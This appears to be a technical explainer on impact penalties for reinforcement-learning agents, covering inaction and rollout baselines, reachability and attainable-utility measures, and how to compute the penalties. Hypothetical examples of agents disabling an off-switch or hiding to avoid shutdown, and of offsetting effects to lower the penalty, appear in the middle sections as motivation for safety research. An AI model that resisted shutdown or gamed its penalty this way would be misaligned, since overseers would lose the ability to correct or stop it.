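# Rollout baselines for impact penalties: simulating what would have happened without the agent's action

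## Impact penalties and what a one-step comparison misses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An impact penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from that reward, and it grows with how far the agent has moved the world from some reference state. Researchers proposed it as a general guard against side effects, which are damage the agent does on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to. The reference state is usually the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The simplest version compares one step of acting with one step of doing nothing, while rollout baselines simulate both futures for many steps.

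### Why a task reward leaves so much out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot loses nothing by knocking the vase over, and it may well finish sooner. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room holds many other things the robot could damage (the paper mentions electrical sockets and walls), and listing them all may not be feasible. A reward function that covers only the box in effect gives no weight to anything else, so an agent that optimises it will accept major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the box.

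Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the designer's intended reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to write down, since the designer built the agent for that task. Designers leave many things out of the environment part because it has to cover whatever else might happen, including everything that should stay as it is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) likewise traces side effects to features that looked irrelevant to the designer but turned out to matter.

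People have already arranged most of the places where agents work to suit human needs, so a careless change is more likely to make such a place worse than better. One possible general remedy is therefore to penalise change itself, as a crude stand-in for the part of the reward that covers the environment. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the crudeness with an imagined AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system picks the reaction with the least waste, but that waste may be mostly poison, while a reaction with more waste would have released only oxygen.

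*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds the same worry beyond toy robots, in work on language-model agents that operate software tools. Researchers there have mostly addressed it at evaluation time. ToolEmu, for example, replaces the real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that researchers can find risky actions without doing harm. An impact penalty instead changes the agent's objective.

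### The penalty

At time step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The world then moves to state $s_{t+1}$, perhaps with some randomness. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value $V_r(s)$ is the largest expected discounted total that an agent could collect from state $s$ under the reward function $r$. The Q-value $Q_r(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed as $a$. The no-op action $\varnothing$ has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

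Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, then give the agent this total reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure $d$ expresses their difference as a number, and $\beta$ sets that number's weight relative to the task.

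Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to show why an impact penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward instead of irreversible changes being forbidden. An agent walking from A to B can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer route, but no agent can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but also ban the omelette, even if people badly wanted it. With a penalty, the agent can weigh the damage against the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a penalty of 3 points, the shortcut through the vase gains 1 point, and the omelette gains 50. The agent then walks round the vase but breaks the eggs.

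That only works if $\beta$ is about right. Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range can be narrow. A designer who starts with a high $\beta$ and lowers it in fixed steps may go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

The subtraction predates this notation. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wrote the agent's utility as $U = u - \mu R$, with $u$ for the goal, $R$ for the impact and $\mu$ for the weight on impact. They put an upper bound on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no gain in $u could outweigh a large enough impact. They measured impact against a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal passing through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

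Any action at all shifts particles and, given time, the weather, so a literal comparison of the two worlds would always find them different. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore proposed comparing probabilities over a very large number of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Later researchers kept the subtraction and swapped the AI that never started for an agent that repeats the no-op action, which a computer can simulate. (The swap is not exact. As Lindner and colleagues note, an agent that merely stands there can still influence its surroundings.)

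*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that in this literature the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a target for grading the agent's performance. The baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad. Comparing against it keeps the agent from being penalized for changes it did not cause.

### Which state to compare with

The obvious candidate is the agent's starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. This starting state baseline works well as long as nothing except the agent moves. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid environment, Sushi, to show what happens when other things move too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square. It has two routes of equal length, one of which passes through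 the dish's square and pushes the dish off the belt.

Once the human has eaten, the starting state cannot be restored, and the agent is penalized for a difference it did not cause. Pushing the dish aside keeps the world closer to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take away the human's lunch. Lowering the penalty by stopping changes the agent did not cause is called interference. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency* that even a clock is a problem under this baseline, because its hands move.

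The initial inaction baseline removes that reason. It sets $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, the state the world would now be in if the agent had followed a default policy of no-ops since the start. The human also eats the sushi in that world, so the meal does not affect the penalty.

A second environment from the same paper, Vase, shows a drawback of comparing against a world where the agent never acted. This time the belt carries a vase towards a drop at the end, and the agent earns its reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so most deviation measures penalize the agent at every later step because the vase is intact. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce the remaining penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

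This is offsetting: undoing the agent's own earlier effects, in order to lower the penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a suite of small test environments, had already warned that an agent measured against inaction might restore the default outcome once it had reached its goal. Lindner and colleagues locate the cause in the task reward. The designer paid for the act of removing the vase and attached no reward to the vase being whole afterwards, which was the reason for wanting it removed. (Offsetting can also be welcome. A person who shuts the front door on the way out is undoing an effect of their own.)

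Turner and colleagues avoid both distortions by updating the point of comparison at every step. Their stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would now be in had the agent followed the default policy for its last step only, so doing nothing always incurs zero penalty. On the sushi belt, the dish advances whether or not the agent acts, so there is no penalty. On the vase belt, the agent is penalized for the rescue once, on the step that earns the reward. After that, the vase is safe in the baseline too, and putting it back would count as a new change.

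Each baseline rests on an assumption about what puts the world in order. The starting state baseline assumes the world is already in order when the agent arrives. The initial inaction baseline assumes the processes under way at that moment will put things in order if left alone. According to Turner and colleagues, the stepwise baseline assumes that those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to whatever the agent does. That last assumption suits most places where an agent would work, and the stepwise baseline has remained a common choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons.

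### Turning the difference into a number

A baseline provides a state to compare with the actual one, but the designer still has to decide how to measure the difference between them. Counting differences in position or colour would make the penalty depend on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the world. The main proposals instead compare what an agent could still do from each state.

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. If $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$, then

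$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor for reachability. A state that the agent can certainly reach in three steps has reachability $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$ if $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. The unreachability measure asks how hard it has become to get back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

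With $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps doesn't matter, and in a deterministic world the penalty applies only to irreversible changes. Reversible changes also incur a small penalty when $\gamma_r$ is below 1.

The measure has a bad flaw. Any irreversible act takes it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without paying more for being unable to go back. Relative reachability repairs this by averaging over all states, not just the baseline:

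$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z} \max\big(R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z),\, 0\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state $z$. Breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. Calculating the penalty exactly requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is feasible to compute in a small grid but hardly anywhere else.

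The attainable utility measure grew out of a post by Alexander Turner, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which argued that impact is change in an agent's ability to achieve goals. Spending resources on one goal takes them away from others, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them; Turner counts both as impact. In the notation used so far, with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions that measure impact and do not define the task,

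$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Turner and colleagues write the penalty with Q-values, as the sum of $|Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)|$ over the auxiliary functions, divided by a scaling term. This still compares acting with not acting. If each auxiliary reward depends only on the state and the world is deterministic, every term is $\gamma$ times the corresponding difference in values. The auxiliary functions need not resemble what the designer wants, and randomly generated ones worked in the paper's experiments.

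Relative reachability penalises only decreases, through the $\max(\cdot, 0)$ in its formula, while attainable utility penalises all change, through an absolute value. Either measure could use either rule. The argument for penalising only decreases is that nobody minds if the agent becomes more able to do what people want. Turner and colleagues object with the case of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off unless it does something about it. In the baseline the agent is switched off and can attain nothing, so hiding in the factory increases its attainable utility. Only a penalty on all change would penalise that increase.

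Penalising all change also penalises improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. The penalty would discourage the agent from using it.

The choice of deviation measure can soften the faults of a baseline. In the rescued vase example with the initial inaction baseline, an intact vase leaves more states reachable than a broken one. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only decreases therefore does not penalise the rescue, and the agent has no penalty to offset. If the measure penalises all change, the agent again has a reason to put the vase back. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these results from DeepMind's safety researchers, describes the deviation measure as a filter for the properties of the baseline. A filter can only remove information, so if the comparison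 between two states contains no trace of some harm, no choice of $d$ can make the penalty reflect it.

### The vase that breaks later

The stepwise baseline has this problem with delayed effects, which are consequences of an action that appear only some steps later. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt this time, perhaps because the vase was in its way.

Right after the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is intact in both the real world and the baseline, where it still stands in its original place. Only its position differs, and the agent could reverse that by lifting the vase off the belt, so the penalty is small or zero. The agent then continues with its task. The baseline for the next step starts with the vase already on the belt, so the vase moves along one square in both versions. When the vase later reaches the end and breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, because one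 step of doing nothing would not have saved it. As a result, no step of the episode carries a penalty for the broken vase.

Attainable utility has the same problem, even though a value is already a sum over the future. $V_r(s)$ assumes that from the next step onwards the agent does whatever is best for the auxiliary function $r$. If $r$ rewards intact vases, the best policy is to walk back and lift the vase off the belt, so an intact vase remains attainable and the value hardly drops. But the real agent is pursuing its own task and never follows that policy, so the value describes a future that won't happen.

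Turner and colleagues quantify the shortfall with an example. An agent will be shut down unless it chooses an action called "disable" within the first two steps, and the single auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. They give the Q-value of disabling at step 1 as $1/(1-\gamma)$ and that of the no-op as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty for disabling is exactly 1. The no-op's Q-value is this high because it assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, which here means disabling the switch at step 2. If disabling were compared with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the paper's default discount factor of 0.996.

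In a 2020 post on the choice of baseline, Krakovna illustrates the same gap with a vase that the agent drops from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, its breaking is the default outcome. This example fits some deviation measures better than others. If nothing can catch a falling vase, no state with that vase intact is reachable once the agent lets go, so relative reachability would record the loss on that step. The belt is the harder case because the vase can still be rescued for a while, and the chance to save it then lapses on a step when it is lost whether the agent acts or not.

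The initial inaction baseline does not have this problem. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase is still intact, so the comparison detects the breakage as soon as it happens. But that baseline also gives the agent a reason to put rescued vases back. Restarting the comparison at every step removes this incentive, but it also stops the penalty from accounting for the agent's earlier actions.

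To keep the stepwise baseline and still penalize breaking the vase, we can simulate what happens after the action. We run the default policy for a number of steps from both the state the action produced and the state a no-op would have produced, then compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues call each simulated sequence an inaction rollout. The vase breaks in the rollout from the real state, because nobody lifts it off the belt, but stays whole in the rollout from the baseline state. The penalty for the breakage therefore applies to the step that caused it, when the agent can still choose a different action.

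Turner's 2018 post already contained the idea. For a plan to open a door, cross the room and sit down, it compares opening the door and then waiting for the rest of the plan with waiting from the start, then repeats the comparison for each later action. Because some effects fade before the waiting ends, the post also suggests keeping the immediate comparison and using whichever penalty is larger. Of the two later papers, the one by Turner and colleagues compares the ends of the two rollouts, while the one by Krakovna and colleagues takes a discounted average over their full length. Both need a model of the environment that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing, starting from any state it might reach.

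## Deciding what the agent does in the simulated future

The designer has to choose a default policy before simulating anything. Krakovna and colleagues use repeated no-ops, but their formulas would work with any other policy.

A commenter on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) asked whether impact measures judge the default itself, so that a default in which somebody dies counts as worse than a harmless one. Krakovna, posting as Vika, replied that they don't, and that if nobody had deployed the agent and a person died, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. This is convincing for an agent that has not started work, but an agent already steering a car is in a different position because nobody else is steering it.

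### When doing nothing causes the damage

The no-op is a reasonable default for many machines. A cleaning robot that stops moving mostly leaves the room as it is. But Amodei and colleagues (2016) noted that if a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may be far from passive. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend this concern to any task that requires a series of actions and in which a sudden interruption does harm.

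Lindner and colleagues require a default that harms neither the surroundings nor the AI system itself. An agent driving on a highway can't meet that requirement by doing nothing, because the car would probably crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which begins the inaction from the previous state, when the car is at full speed. Beginning it at the start of the episode may not help, because the car would already have been moving if the agent took over from a human driver.

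A simulated crash is harmless in itself, but it can hide the agent's side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any point would lead to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the spill adds nothing to the penalty, because the car ends up wrecked in both futures.

How completely the coffee disappears depends on how the designer compares the two futures. Suppose the default policy crashes the car after $m$ steps, the deviation measure puts the difference between a clean car and a stained one at $D$, and after the crash the stain makes no difference. If the designer compares only the ends of two rollouts longer than $m$ steps, the penalty for the coffee is zero. A discounted average over the whole rollout gives

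$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k D = (1-\gamma^m)\,D$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a crash after three steps, that is about 3% of $D$. The single-step comparison uses only the state right after the spill, so its penalty would have been the full $D$. Simulating further therefore makes this case worse, because the default policy has more time to cause damage. The designer can also keep the immediate comparison, as Turner suggested in 2018, which restores the penalty for spilling the coffee. The immediate comparison would still miss the shopping that spoils an hour later because the agent switched off the cool box.

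The same calculation applies to anything else the default policy destroys. If the heavy box lands on a glass cabinet in both rollouts, the agent can crack the cabinet now and incur almost no penalty.

A destructive default can also lead to penalties for good driving. Say one turn of the wheel takes the car round the last bend and onto a straight. The car then survives in the rollout from the real state but crashes in the baseline. A measure that penalises all change, such as attainable utility, therefore penalises the agent for not crashing. A measure that penalises only decreases gives no penalty here, though it still misses the coffee.

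### Defaults that keep the car on the road

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default for the driver. The car then stays intact in both futures but the stain lasts in only one, so the penalty for the coffee returns. Such behaviour is difficult to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider asking an expert to design a policy known to be safe in the given environment, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call safe defaults for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties are usable there.

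The default need not be good at the task, though. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting from a known safe but suboptimal policy and improving on it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a related method, which subtracts a multiple of a harm rate from the outcome. Harm is measured against a reference action, which the designer can also choose, either by fixing it in advance or by taking it from a baseline policy. In one example, surgery may leave early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive option would, so the sensible reference for them may well be another treatment rather than no treatment.

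A designer could also train the default policy instead of writing it by hand. In the comments under Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" inaction policy, as a rough guide to what should normally happen, and using it for the stepwise baseline. Somebody would still have to check that the weaker policy's behavior is acceptable, because if it knocks over vases, the agent can knock over the same vases without penalty.

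A more capable default causes the opposite problem, because an impact penalty would then punish the agent for failing to help. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* raises a similar objection to Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which is roughly scoring well on a stand-in for the real objective while doing badly on the objective itself. Their definition lets the user pick any reference policy, and an agent can do worse than a good reference without doing harm.

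Random actions don't solve the problem either. According to the same paper, an agent acting at random in the building game Minecraft would hardly disturb the world, but in some other environment it might change nearly everything.

### Leaving the work to people

The other family of defaults removes the agent instead of having it do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline was a world in which the AI was never turned on, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a similar one. Its "baseline value" is the expected discounted reward, under the designer's true preferences, if nobody deployed an agent. The paper gives this world its own transition rule, separate from all the agent's actions, so the definition doesn't need a no-op.

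People keep working in this simulated future. In the paper's small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 reflects the good state things are already in and 3.7 the further improvement from human activity. An agent that stops acting in the middle of a job can easily leave things worse than if it had never been there. In driving, the agent's absence means that a human is driving or the car is in a garage. Similarly, the baseline in Lindner and colleagues' waste example is a hypothetical chemical plant that isn't operating, which is very different from a running plant whose controller has stopped sending commands.

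Non-deployment fits the stepwise baseline badly because that baseline starts from the state the agent has just left, and by then the agent has already been deployed. Delegation avoids this problem, since an agent can in principle hand control to a human from any state. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a reference of this sort in 2021, for a setting in which the agent decides at every step whether to act or delegate. The reference is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes it as closely related to its own baseline value, and the no-op baselines of the side-effects literature as akin to it.

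These references give similar answers as long as people would carry on normally in each case, but different answers once people rely on the agent. When the agent is driving a car, a passenger asleep in the back seat can't readily take over, and even an alert one needs a moment to take the wheel.

### Inaction or what people expected

Krakovna and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, debated online what baseline people use when judging how much someone else has affected them. Krakovna thought people naturally compare the other person's action with that person doing nothing. Shah thought they compare it with what they had expected that person to do. The two baselines give the same result when a stranger steps on someone's foot or steals their wallet, since people don't usually expect a particular stranger to do either.

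Shah used a traffic example to distinguish stepwise inaction from a baseline of what was expected. Stepwise inaction compares the actual road with one where all the other drivers have just fallen into a coma. That road would be full of accidents and jams, so by this measure the other drivers have a huge impact on each driver simply by continuing to drive. When impact is measured against what was expected, normal driving has almost none, while a driver who loses consciousness and causes an accident has a large impact.

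Krakovna agreed that the stepwise form has problems and suggested inaction from the beginning instead, so that the other driver never leaves the garage. Shah replied that it is hard to say when the beginning was for a human, while a reinforcement learning agent has a clear start to each episode. Shah added that the roads would always be empty if everyone else stayed in the garage, so a driver who can't go 120 mph would be feeling the impact of other people all the time.

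Krakovna objected that expectation is also a counterfactual, and one that requires a lot of information from people. It may not even be well defined, because someone can be surprised by an outcome and still feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to write it in code. He had meant it to describe what people call impactful, though he thought the driving example still counted against stepwise inaction as a penalty.

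Expectation is probably more useful to a builder as a check on a default than as the default itself. It also has a version of the coffee problem, because once people expect a robot to scuff the walls, the robot receives no penalty for doing so.

### One policy for the baseline, another for the rollout

The default policy chooses the single step that produces the baseline state, then determines how both futures continue. Krakovna and colleagues use the same policy for both, but a designer can use different ones. For example, the driver's baseline step could be a no-op, after which both rollouts follow the road. If the car can recover from one step without steering, the penalty again counts the spilled coffee. If the agent actually takes the no-op, the penalty is still zero, because both futures start from the same state and continue under the same policy.

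Lindner and colleagues propose a bigger change. They note that if inaction follows every simulated action, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They regard inaction as the logical choice for continuing the baseline, but suggest continuing from the agent's action with something else, such as the agent's current policy. Amodei and colleagues had sketched much the same comparison in 2016, between the agent's current policy and a passive policy.

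If the two futures follow different policies, the penalty no longer measures the effect of a single action. Suppose the agent's policy will break a vase ten steps from now. At every step until then, the simulation of that policy includes the broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty repeatedly for one vase, and taking a no-op now doesn't bring the penalty to zero. The penalty also changes whenever training changes the policy.

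Naiff and Goel consider letting the agent commit to a whole policy for the next $\tau$ steps, and find this equivalent to an initial inaction baseline that starts now and lasts $\tau$ steps. The agent may then offset its effects within that window, and the penalty misses effects delayed beyond it. They aren't very concerned about short-term offsetting, but they consider it more dangerous to reverse changes from long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

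Continuing both futures with the agent's own policy lets the jumper land in each, but it can hide damage the policy causes. If the policy would break the vase, it also does so in the baseline, one step later, and the vase ends up broken in both futures. The penalty in Turner and colleagues' off-switch example was too low for the same reason, because the no-op only delayed the act.

### Questions for a proposed default policy

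**Is the default safe over the whole horizon?** A default that is harmless for one step may cause damage over fifty. A reviewer can run it alone, from states in the middle of the task as well as from the start, and list what it destroys. The penalty will protect those things poorly or not at all. The test should include anything the agent may already have started, such as a car rolling towards a red light or a subagent that keeps working while the agent does nothing.

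The options differ in how much the designer must model. No-op rollouts need only a partial model of the environment, as Vika points out, while rollouts of the agent's own policy need a complete one. A policy of following the road falls in between, since the model must at least cover steering. Delegating to a human requires a model of what the human would do, which may be harder to build than the agent.

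Writing a safe default by hand requires knowledge of the task, so it brings back some of the work that an impact penalty was meant to save. This may be acceptable for a single product such as a car, but a general-purpose agent would need a suitable default for each kind of work it takes on.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an AI agent's actions roughly as an insurer would. Its safe default is the action that keeps the same intent but commits to as little as possible in the outside world, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The contract fixes this default in advance so that the operator can't see the price first and then choose the default that gives the lowest one. Developers who tune an impact penalty face a similar temptation if they can keep adjusting the default until the penalty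 no longer hinders the agent.

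## Simulating the two futures and computing the penalty

Once the designer has a default policy, computing the penalty requires a simulator to run that policy and a set of value functions to score the states it reaches. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of its small grid worlds for the simulation. The agent estimated the value functions during training from its own moves.

### The procedure

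The program goes through these steps for every action the agent takes:

1. Save a complete copy of the current state $s_t$.
2. Let the agent take its action $a_t$ and record the state that follows, $s_{t+1}$.
3. Load the saved copy, apply the no-op and record the result as the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$.
4. Run the default policy forward from $s_{t+1}$. Call the states on this actual path $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, with $x_0 = s_{t+1}$.
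5. Run the default policy forward for the same number of steps from $s'_{t+1}$. Call the states on this baseline path $y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots$, with $y_0 = s'_{t+1}$.
6. For each auxiliary reward function $r$, find the values $V_r(x_k)$ and $V_r(y_k)$.
7. Combine the differences between those values into one number $d$, and subtract $\beta d$ from the agent's reward for $a_t$.

The program then discards both simulated futures. The agent continues from $s_{t+1}$, and the program simulates a new pair for its next action. A good first test of the code is a step where the agent chose the no-op. The penalty there should be zero if the world is deterministic.

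The copy in step 1 has to include everything that affects the future, even things the agent can't see. Suppose the conveyor belt moves on every second tick of a hidden counter. If the copy leaves out the counter, a vase may break at different times in the two futures, and the agent will incur a penalty for a bug in the simulator.

An agent that plans ahead can run the whole procedure before acting by simulating step 2 as well. Naiff and Goel call this kind of comparison a future inaction baseline. They see it as an advantage that both branches start from the present, because the agent only has to predict what its options would cause and never has to reconstruct a past in which it stayed idle. Lindner and colleagues treat the simulation as part of the deviation measure, while Naiff and Goel treat it as part of the baseline, but the calculation is the same. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering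 Future Tasks* (2020) describes inaction rollouts as usually used with the stepwise baseline.

Step 6 needs value functions, and researchers have obtained them in two ways. Turner and colleagues first trained an agent without rollouts to learn Q-values for 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions over 6,000 episodes. Their planning agents then reused those Q-values and added the simulation. Krakovna and colleagues' agent learned reachability while acting. It started by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and each move added a connection.

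Value estimates learned from experience can be wrong in a rollout, because the default policy may lead to states the agent has never visited. For example, an agent that has never let a vase break hasn't learned what it can still do afterwards. Under the initial settings just described, the unfamiliar state would look like a dead end, so the penalty could be far too large. A builder should therefore check the value estimates along the simulated paths as well as the paths the agent normally takes.

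Actions that end the episode also cause a problem. Nothing is attainable afterward, so every auxiliary value on the actual path is 0, while the baseline path keeps its values. Turner and colleagues saw the effect in their agent without rollouts. They divide the penalty by the sum of the no-op's auxiliary Q-values, so finishing the task incurs a scaled penalty of exactly 1, which they multiply by a weight $\lambda$. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, which leaves the agent with $1-\lambda$. This is 0.33 at their default of $\lambda = 0.67$, but with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never reaches the goal. Simulating more steps doesn't help if the episode stays over throughout. The builder could instead let the simulated world keep running after the task is complete.

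### What a value means partway along a rollout

The default policy takes the world from $x_0$ to $x_k$, and $V_r(x_k)$ assumes that the agent acts optimally for $r$ from then on. So $V_r(x_k)$ is the reward the agent could still collect under $r$ after doing nothing for $k$ steps.

At $k = 0$ there is no period of doing nothing, so the vase on the belt still counts as safe. Each further step of the rollout delays the rescue by one step, until the rescue comes too late.

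Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single auxiliary function whose value is 1 while the vase can still be saved and 0 once it has broken. The agent puts the vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. The values along the two paths are:

| Simulated step $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual path, $V(x_k)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline path, $V(y_k)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single-step comparison uses only the column for $k = 0$, so its penalty is 0. The difference between the paths first appears at $k = 2$.

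This example assumes that the agent can save the vase right up to the moment it breaks. If the agent needed an extra step to walk back to the belt, $V(x_1)$ would already be 0, because a rescue starting from $x_1$ would be too late. The calculation counts the loss as soon as rescue becomes impossible, which can be well before anything breaks.

In step 6, a rollout can only reveal a change that affects at least one of the auxiliary values. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an online discussion of these penalties, gives an example of this problem in which the auxiliary function rewards the agent for pressing a red button itself. If some other machine pressed the button, that would not affect the reward, however long the simulation ran.

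### Comparing the futures at one moment

The simplest way to combine the values is to compare the two paths at their last simulated step. If the horizon is $H$ steps, the penalty for one auxiliary function is

$$\big|V_r(y_H) - V_r(x_H)\big|$$

Turner and colleagues use this method. They draw the two futures as branches of a tree and compare the Q-values at the leaves. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the method with the same off-switch example.

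For the vase, the final-step comparison gives 0 if the simulation stops at $k = 1$ and 1 if it stops at $k = 2$. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this comparison is easy to compute but misses any effect that arrives after the chosen step. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the planning agents simulated an action and then no-ops until time step 9. If that means step 9 of the episode, an action at step 8 had only one simulated step after it, which would be too few for the vase to break.

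The comparison also misses effects that fade before the last step. If the agent blocks a corridor for three steps and the simulation runs for four, the corridor is clear in both futures when the program compares them.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's 2018 post, dealt with fading effects in its penalty on whole plans. Suppose the agent plans the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Let $e_t$ be the state the agent expects to end up in if it carries out the first $t$ actions and then waits for the remaining $n - t$ steps. The long-term penalty for action $a_t$ compares how much the agent could achieve under each auxiliary function from $e_t$ with how much it could achieve from $e_{t-1}$.

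Suppose a cat is in the room during the post's plan to open a door, cross the room and sit down. The cat will slip out on the third step if the door is open, and an auxiliary function has value 1 while the cat is indoors. The agent compares four versions of the plan:

| Version | What the agent does | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| $e_0$ | wait, wait, wait | 1 |
| $e_1$ | open, wait, wait | 0 |
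| $e_2$ | open, cross, wait | 0 |
| $e_3$ | open, cross, sit | 0 |

The long-term penalties are 1 for opening the door, 0 for crossing the room and 0 for sitting down. The agent therefore receives the whole penalty for the escape when it takes the action that caused it, even though the cat leaves two steps later.

All four versions end at the same moment, which gives this method a useful property. By the triangle inequality, the separate penalties add up to at least the difference between carrying out the whole plan and waiting throughout:

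$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big|V_r(e_t) - V_r(e_{t-1})\big| \;\ge\; \big|V_r(e_n) - V_r(e_0)\big|$$

The agent can't hide a large change by dividing it among many small actions. Turner makes the same argument about the size of actions. If a designer splits "open the door" into turning the handle and pushing, the total penalty stays the same or rises.

The total penalty can also rise when nothing goes wrong. If the agent shuts the door instead of sitting down, in time to keep the cat in, $e_3$ leads to a final value of 1, and the three penalties are 1, 0 and 1. They total 2 even though the plan leaves the cat indoors, because stopping halfway would have let it out.

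The agent behaved similarly in a small test environment in the post, where it had to reach a goal without running over a dog. If it stepped into the dog's path early in its plan, the simulated waiting would leave it standing in the way, so it held back until near the end, when little waiting remained. Turner had expected such plans to be a problem, but he also saw a benefit. If a plan has a low penalty at every step, people can interrupt it by switching the agent off.

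Effects that fade during the wait are the reason for the post's rule of using the larger of the immediate and long-term penalties. Turner gives the example of an agent that temporarily improves itself. The extra ability may be gone by the end of the plan, but it shows up in a comparison made straight after the action. Applied to the two simulated paths, the rule is

$$\max\Big(\big|V_r(y_0) - V_r(x_0)\big|,\; \big|V_r(y_H) - V_r(x_H)\big|\Big)$$

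(The post first adds up the differences for all the auxiliary functions and then takes the larger total. With one function, the two versions agree.)

Because only the larger penalty counts, an agent whose action already has a large delayed effect could add an equally large temporary effect without increasing its penalty. The post's remedy is to halve the agent's allowance of impact, which doubles the weight of every penalty. This works because the larger penalty is always at least half the sum of the two, but it also makes the agent more cautious about actions that have only one kind of effect.

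The designer sets the allowance using a reference action. Turner imagines a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and measures other penalties in units of that action's impact. The designer then decides how many paperclips' worth of impact to allow. The agent has to recalculate the unit at each step and incurs a prohibitive penalty for trying to make it larger.

Even with the immediate comparison, the rule compares the two futures only at their first and last states. Suppose the agent pushes a trolley, which rolls into a doorway one step later, blocks it for three steps and rolls on. The doorway is clear just after the push and again at step 4, so if the simulation stops there, the penalty is zero.

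### Adding up the whole path

Krakovna and colleagues avoid choosing a single moment by averaging over the entire rollout. They define the rollout value of a state as

$$RV_r(x_0) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k V_r(x_k)$$

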